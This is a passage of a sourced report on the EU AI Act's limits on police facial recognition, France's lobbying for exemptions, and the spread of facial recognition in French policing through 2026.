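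Hakobyan was also disappointed that Parliament had given in to pressure from member states and abandoned its "unconditional ban on live facial recognition". Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* also described the deal as a departure from the June position. Parliament's negotiators emphasized what they had won, including mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments, and Brando Benifei, one of the two who led Parliament's work on the Act, credited "the European Parliament's resilience".

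The third complaint was that the Act does not restrict exports. Hakobyan called it a "dangerous double standard" to let companies profit abroad from technologies that the EU considers intolerable at home. This is accurate for his example, social scoring, because the Act bans both the sale and the use of such systems within the EU. For live facial recognition, however, WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) explains that the Act bans police from using the systems but does not ban anyone from putting them on the market. European companies can therefore sell them at home too, which leaves the Act even further from the ban on development, sale and export that Amnesty wanted. Hakobyan had explained his concern about exports during the negotiations, saying in Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* that China had used surveillance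 systems from French, Swedish and Dutch companies against the Uyghurs.

When Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, Hakobyan repeated the point about exports in Amnesty International's statement and also criticised the Act's unequal protection for migrants and its lack of accountability and transparency. The last criticism relates to the registration rules, under which police and migration authorities enter their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. AlgorithmWatch and its partners objected that this shuts out journalists, researchers and the people affected.

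Katia Roux does not appear to have commented publicly on either occasion. In its February 2025 press kit for the Paris summit, Amnesty International France asked states to refuse military, policing and national-security exemptions that are unreserved or disproportionate, which leaves room for a narrow and justified one. The 2024 coalition analysis also accepted that national security can justify exceptions if someone assesses them case by case. Neither document extends that flexibility to facial recognition for identification, which the French section wanted outlawed.

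### Guidelines, and a delay

Two days after the ban on live identification took effect in February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the 135-page guidelines provide legal explanations and practical examples but are not binding. National regulators still use them. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur bases its overview of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on them.

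When Roux testified to the deputies on 25 March 2026, the Commission had already proposed reopening the Act through the digital omnibus. She defended the EU's digital laws as imperfect but the best protection available. According to the transcript in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 9* (2026), she said that parts of the AI Act were not yet in force and that the EU already seemed to be tilting the balance towards companies. She called the omnibus deregulation rather than simplification, and wanted the laws strictly enforced. She also warned about policing, without singling out facial recognition.

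Six weeks later, on 7 May, Parliament and the Council agreed on the part of the omnibus that deals with AI. It delays the duties on retrospective identification. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems of this kind apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* now gives the new date. The ban on live identification is unchanged. Article 5 now also prohibits AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and those that produce child sexual abuse material.

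Some police forces may have much longer. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations including Amnesty International, notes that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already on the market into line. The new regulation clarifies that a model counts as on the market from the date its first unit went on sale in the EU. A force could therefore buy another copy of an older model in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply, if the design had not changed significantly. The nine organisations urged members of the European Parliament to vote the omnibus down. They also complained that lawmakers had added new bans but had again left companies free to export prohibited systems.

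Article 26(10) did not yet bind the French authorities when Gérald Darmanin announced in November 2026 that they would use facial recognition to identify protesters. Any limits had to come from French law and the EU's older rules on police data.

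## What France did to obtain the exemptions

Until January 2025, campaigners had mostly blamed "member states" in general for the exemptions. On 22 January, Maggiore and colleagues named France in an investigation for Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists, published with partners including the French outlet Disclose. They had analysed more than 100 documents from the closed meetings of Coreper, the ambassadors' committee, and spoken to several people who took part in the negotiations. Three French requests concern biometrics and security.

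### Three requests

On 18 November 2022, while the ambassadors were preparing the Council's position, the French representative told them that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs". According to the journalists, the draft exempted only the military, and France wanted an exemption for any authority acting for national security. The governments of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden sided with France at a later meeting. Article 2(3) of the adopted Act contains a national-security exclusion.

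France did not invent this clause. The word "maintained" suggests that some version was already in the draft. Verfassungsblog traces the wording to 2021, when member states reacted to the Court of Justice's rulings on stored telephone and internet data by trying to put an almost identical exception into another EU law, the ePrivacy Regulation.

France made its second request in writing on 24 November 2023, two weeks before the final deal. It told the Council that it was "very important to preserve the possibility of searching for a person" by signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge or an accessory. The person had to be involved in violent extremism or present a terrorist risk. Maggiore and colleagues name no other government that supported this request, but Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*, published the text of a similar proposal that the Council tabled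 in the December trilogue. It would have allowed software to sort people by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation if the trait had a direct link with a specific crime or threat.

The final Act does not include that clause. It bans such categorisation but makes a vaguely worded exception for law enforcement. If the courts read the exception as broadly as Maggiore and colleagues do, France got more than it asked for, because the exception does not mention terrorism or extremism.

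The third request was for a longer list of crimes that would justify live facial recognition. France made it in late November 2023 with Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary. Several states wanted dozens of additions but did not get them. The text that Henning published lists nineteen crimes, and the final law lists sixteen, without computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

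### How much of this was France's doing

The minutes and the letter are good evidence of what France wanted. Maggiore and colleagues write that France "strategically engineered" the amendments, but this is an inference from the requests, the final text and the accounts of people who were there, some of them anonymous.

France and the eight countries that supported it on national security represented more than 40% of the EU's population, enough to block the Act in the Council. This support makes it hard to say how much France achieved alone. According to a source quoted by Disclose, France was the only country to ask for a total exclusion of policing. Other governments may have supported a narrower version, but one source is not enough to establish that.

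The Council's position of December 2022, adopted less than three weeks after the French request, already excluded national security, military and defence uses. The exemption for AI systems that it tabled a year later covered only military and defence uses, but the adopted Act includes national security again. Agence Europe's *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, written just before the ambassadors' vote of 2 February 2024, reports that countries "led by France" were still trying to change parts of the text. This independently supports the claim that France led, but it does not show that France restored national security to the exemption.

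Greece also wanted exemptions, for prisons and border zones, and Spain, which chaired the Council's work in late 2023, defended predictive policing. Parliament was divided. Henning, citing Euractiv, reported that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, while Brando Benifei opposed them. An official who was in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the exhausted negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning.

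### The government's answer

The French government did not respond to the journalists before publication, but a week later it had to answer in the National Assembly. Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked in question no. 331 to the government (*Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*) whom the authorities wanted to search for and on what grounds. He quoted the French letter about religious and political signs but left out its condition about extremism and terrorism.

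Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, said that France had asked for exemptions "as we do systematically". He argued that some provisions would have made France and Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools, and that the EU could not impose rules on national security because it belongs to the member states. When Bernalicis replied that the government was willing to leave ethnic, religious, political and trade-union profiling to the state, Barrot called out "No!"

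Barrot's second reason is a serious defence of the November 2022 request. It does not cover the longer list of crimes, since armed robbery and arson are normally matters for the police and the courts. He also did not explain the letter about badges.

His first reason better fits a different dispute, over foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were also resisting rules for these models. Henning reports that negotiators settled this after their first sitting, and that the prohibitions and the exemptions for security forces then caused more discussion. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, criticised the three governments that month for their position on foundation models. In her statement, published by Amnesty International, she also asked EU states to end the use and export of mass surveillance technology, but she did not accuse France of lobbying for it.

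On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned the other ambassadors that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not permit wider use of surveillance technologies. In May 2025 Bernalicis, in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, asked the government which companies had helped to form its position, and mentioned the French AI developer Mistral. It was reasonable to raise the possibility of industrial influence, but his question does not show that Mistral wanted the police exemptions.

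### What Amnesty France said about Brussels

Amnesty International France had asked the government for the opposite of what it was seeking. Its petition to the president of the Republic called on France to work within the EU for an AI regulation that really protected human rights and banned mass surveillance and discriminatory targeted surveillance. It also asked him to:

- end the algorithmic video surveillance created for the Olympics;
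- ban biometric recognition and categorisation;
- support a worldwide ban on making, selling, exporting and using facial recognition for identification.

The petition is undated. Amnesty International France probably wrote it between the spring of 2023 and the AI Act's adoption, because it refers to the Olympics law as adopted and treats the EU regulation as still undecided. It does not mention the Coreper meetings or the French letter.

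The findings about France's lobbying come from the journalists' investigation. Roux does not appear to have commented on the lobbying, either during the talks or after the investigation. Her closest known comment to the negotiations is a criticism of the resulting exceptions. On 12 June 2024, a month before the EU published the Act, the Thomson Reuters Foundation quoted her as saying, "This is not a ban. That's actually an authorisation for law enforcement agencies." She added that the excepted situations were "the most problematic ones". The article does not name the law, but it refers to exceptions for national security and migration, which suggests that the law is the AI Act.

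### The Olympics law

While its diplomats negotiated in Brussels, the government was legalising another kind of surveillance at home. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 allowed algorithms to analyse live camera images at sporting, festive and cultural events, in the surrounding areas, on public transport and on the roads leading there. The trial was to run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games. A later decree specified what the software could look for:

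- people or vehicles moving against the flow;
- people in prohibited zones;
- crowd movements;
- overcrowding;
- abandoned packages;
- weapons;
- a person on the ground;
- fire.

The law excluded facial recognition. *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*, by Félix Tréguer, a researcher and member of La Quadrature du Net, reports that the sports minister, Amélie Oudéa-Castéra, said in the parliamentary debates that the government did not want a biometric identification system "either now or in the future". Tréguer accuses ministers of a double game. The charge is not fully convincing for the national-security exclusion, since a government can defend its powers without planning to use them. It is stronger for the third request, because France asked for more grounds for live facial recognition only months after the law had passed.

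Amnesty International France argued in May 2023 that the law went far beyond the Games, set a precedent in the EU and was a dangerous step towards normalising intrusive technology. Roux made the same case publicly a year later, saying she feared the Games would accustom people to automated surveillance and so make facial recognition easier to introduce. She explained that Amnesty was already campaigning against facial recognition, even though the authorities were not going to use it at the Games, because it would be too late to start once it was in use.

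Matthias Houllier, co-founder of Wintics, one of four companies the government had hired, answered that the trial was "strictly limited" to the eight uses in the law. He said that detecting crowd movements could not be turned into recognising people by their gait, and that the design of the Wintics software made it "absolutely impossible", even for advanced engineers, to use it for facial recognition.

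Houllier was replying to a claim about software, but Roux's claim was mainly about politics. Even if Wintics was entirely right about its product, the state could later buy another one for the same cameras, and the public would already be used to them. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made the technical objection, saying that such infrastructure is "always one software update away" from far more invasive surveillance. According to *Proposition de loi visant à l’interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale* (Martin, Panot and colleagues, 2025), the French national police had used Briefcam, an Israeli video-analysis program, since 2015 without a legal framework, and its facial recognition function had been active by default since 2018. This does not show that Wintics's product could do the same.

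### A trial that was hard to end

In June 2024 Senator Agnès Canayer told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the technology would not be "optimal" at the Games, but that they would be "a great playground to experiment with it". On 25 September, shortly after the Games ended and before the official evaluation was available, the Paris police prefect told deputies that he favoured making the system permanent.

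It reached the interior ministry in early 2025. Bernalicis described its findings as mixed, with limited effects on security and warnings about privacy and mass surveillance. Martin and colleagues called it lukewarm, and Tréguer called the results inconclusive. All of them oppose the technology, and none cites a detection rate or a number of false alarms. Their descriptions agree but do not show which of the eight functions worked.

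Parliament voted anyway to extend the trial to 2027, through an amendment to a transport security law. The Constitutional Council struck the extension down on 24 April 2025. When Tréguer wrote later that year, the government was trying again through the law for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

The technology was also moving towards shops. In January 2026 a committee of the National Assembly adopted Midy's (2026) *Amendement n° CL26* to a bill on digital tools for protecting shopkeepers. Roux's warning about normalisation thus looks sound, although lawmakers still barred the systems from using facial recognition or processing biometric data, and allowed them only to signal that something deserved attention.

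On 17 April 2025 Martin and colleagues, all deputies of La France insoumise or its allies, had proposed to make that line permanent. Their bill's single article would forbid anyone to install, activate or use facial recognition to identify a person. They cited Amnesty's demand for a ban without exceptions. Their definition seems broader than Amnesty's, because it also covers authentication against a database and applies even if the person consents. The Assembly referred the bill to its law committee.

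### Facial recognition comes back

In 2022, as interior minister, Gérald Darmanin said he opposed facial recognition. In May 2025, as justice minister, he called it part of the solution to insecurity and announced a working group to legalise its real-time use. Bruno Retailleau, his successor at the interior ministry, called for "highly regulated" live use in criminal investigations. These statements came less than two months after the Olympics trial was due to end, and they are the best evidence for Roux's prediction.

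But interest in facial recognition predated the Olympics law and its trial. In 2019, Cédric O, then the junior minister for digital affairs, proposed testing it at the 2024 Games, and Nice tried it at its carnival. According to Tréguer, the government fell back on algorithmic video surveillance because facial recognition was politically too sensitive. Someone who shares Roux's view can read this as the government taking the easier step first.

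In the autumn of 2026, a protest movement that had begun in secondary schools joined a campaign against the high cost of living. Looting and violence accompanied demonstrations on 17 October. LCP's *Les violences du 17 octobre s'invitent dans une audition de Gérald Darmanin* (2026) reports that police had taken 2,513 people into custody by the evening of 19 October. On 2 November, La Quadrature du Net reported Darmanin's announcement about using facial recognition to identify participants in this movement.

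He almost certainly meant recorded images. The interior ministry told La Brèche, in *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), that facial recognition is authorised "en temps différé", after the fact, in the *traitement d'antécédents judiciaires* (TAJ), the national police-records file. The investigation into the looting also relied on recordings. In RTL's *La mobilisation citoyenne peut être précieuse* (2026), the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, asked witnesses to send in their videos and promised investigators would use them all. Filankembo (2026) reports in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs* that police were also searching thousands of hours of footage with an AI tool called Système V.

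The legal basis is therefore the TAJ. The 2012 decree that created it, which Extinction Rebellion quotes in a guide for activists, provides for photographs with the technical characteristics needed for facial recognition, and the code of criminal procedure governs access. Tréguer says the file holds nearly 10 million face photographs, which police may search only in judicial investigations. La Quadrature du Net's *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026) calls this basis very contestable and points out that the file can include people who were questioned by police but never prosecuted. According to Extinction Rebellion, however, judges accepted facial recognition in a trial over Sainte-Soline although the defence argued that it was illegal.

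La Quadrature du Net's word "participants" matters under these rules. If Darmanin meant people suspected of looting, he was describing an existing police practice, but a judicial investigation into particular offences would not normally justify searching for everyone who marched. The search can also recognise only people whose photographs are already in the file, so it should not produce a correct match for a first-time demonstrator with no police record.

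An investigation by Disclose found that some officers were already photographing people during street identity checks with their service phones, called NEO, and immediately comparing the faces with the TAJ. Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry chef in Marseille, said officers who stopped him in April 2025 took his picture and didn't need his papers. In April 2026 the interior minister said the practice was forbidden. In a later question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy cited a video from 19 May that appeared to show an officer doing it in Paris. The deputy also cited police who had received no recent order to stop. The data regulator, the CNIL, has opened checks.

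La Brèche treats these checks as real-time facial recognition. The officer photographs one person in front of them rather than scanning a crowd live, but gets the answer within moments. Facial recognition searches of the TAJ rose from 375,000 in 2019 to nearly a million in 2024, or about 2,500 a day, according to an interior ministry document cited in the Assemblée nationale.

Roux was right that facial recognition would become a larger part of French policing, but most of what had happened by late 2026 did not depend on the Games. Police were searching an older database under a 2012 decree, and had already been doing so hundreds of thousands of times a year before parliament passed the Olympics law. These events do not contradict Houllier, because the searches did not use his company's software. Live identification of people in a crowd, which Darmanin's working group was meant to prepare,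 was still illegal in France.
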